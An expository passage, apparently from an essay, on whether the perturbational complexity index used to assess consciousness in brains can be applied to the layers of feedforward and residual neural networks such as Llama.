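A brain is never in exactly the same state twice, so researchers average the responses to many pulses. A network without random elements gives the same response every time, so one pulse is enough. The subtraction also compares each unit with itself, so the size of the response does not depend on how the units are numbered. In a random network, χ₁ already predicts whether the response fades or grows. Similarly, Maschke and colleagues expect the response to die out in a subcritical brain and spread widely in a supercritical one.

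Complexity is harder to transfer than size, because a high score requires a response that is both widespread and varied. In a fully connected layer, a change to one unit reaches every unit in the next, so local and widespread responses can't be distinguished. Convolutional networks and transformers do have a kind of space, made up of positions in an image or a text. Calculating complexity also involves comparing patterns between layers. In plain networks, the numbering of units in one layer has no fixed relation to the numbering in the next, so the score would mostly reflect how many units passed the threshold.

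Residual networks are again better suited to the experiment. Fernando and Guitchounts replaced Llama's running state at selected layers with points from a grid and followed it through the layers above. The paths tended to correct themselves, and in the lower layers the state behaved as if drawn towards a common course. This resembles the response to a pulse, but the changes were not small, and the grid covered only the two directions in which the state varies most.

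Even in an ideal version of the experiment, a pulse at layer 10, unlike activity in the cortex, couldn't affect earlier layers or return to the units where it started.

The feedforward network also has no spontaneous activity, so its response to a pulse can't be compared with its resting activity, as it can in the cortex. Maschke and colleagues found that resting activity in the cortex predicts the response to a pulse. They also cite experiments on cultured neurons in which stimulation produced the most varied patterns when spontaneous avalanches had no typical size. The network's unperturbed signal does influence the response, since it determines how close the units are to saturation, but that signal is produced by an input and ends at the last layer.

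Nilsen, Arena and Storm (2024), in *Exploring effects of anesthesia on complexity, differentiation, and integrated information*, describe the perturbational index as a promising measure of the capacity for consciousness, and suggest that measures of spontaneous activity may better reflect ongoing dynamics. The perturbational index depends least on ongoing activity, so it is the measure that transfers best to layers. A high score would show that a network's layers can turn a small disturbance into a varied response, but the 0.35 threshold that separated conscious from unconscious people would have no established meaning for networks.
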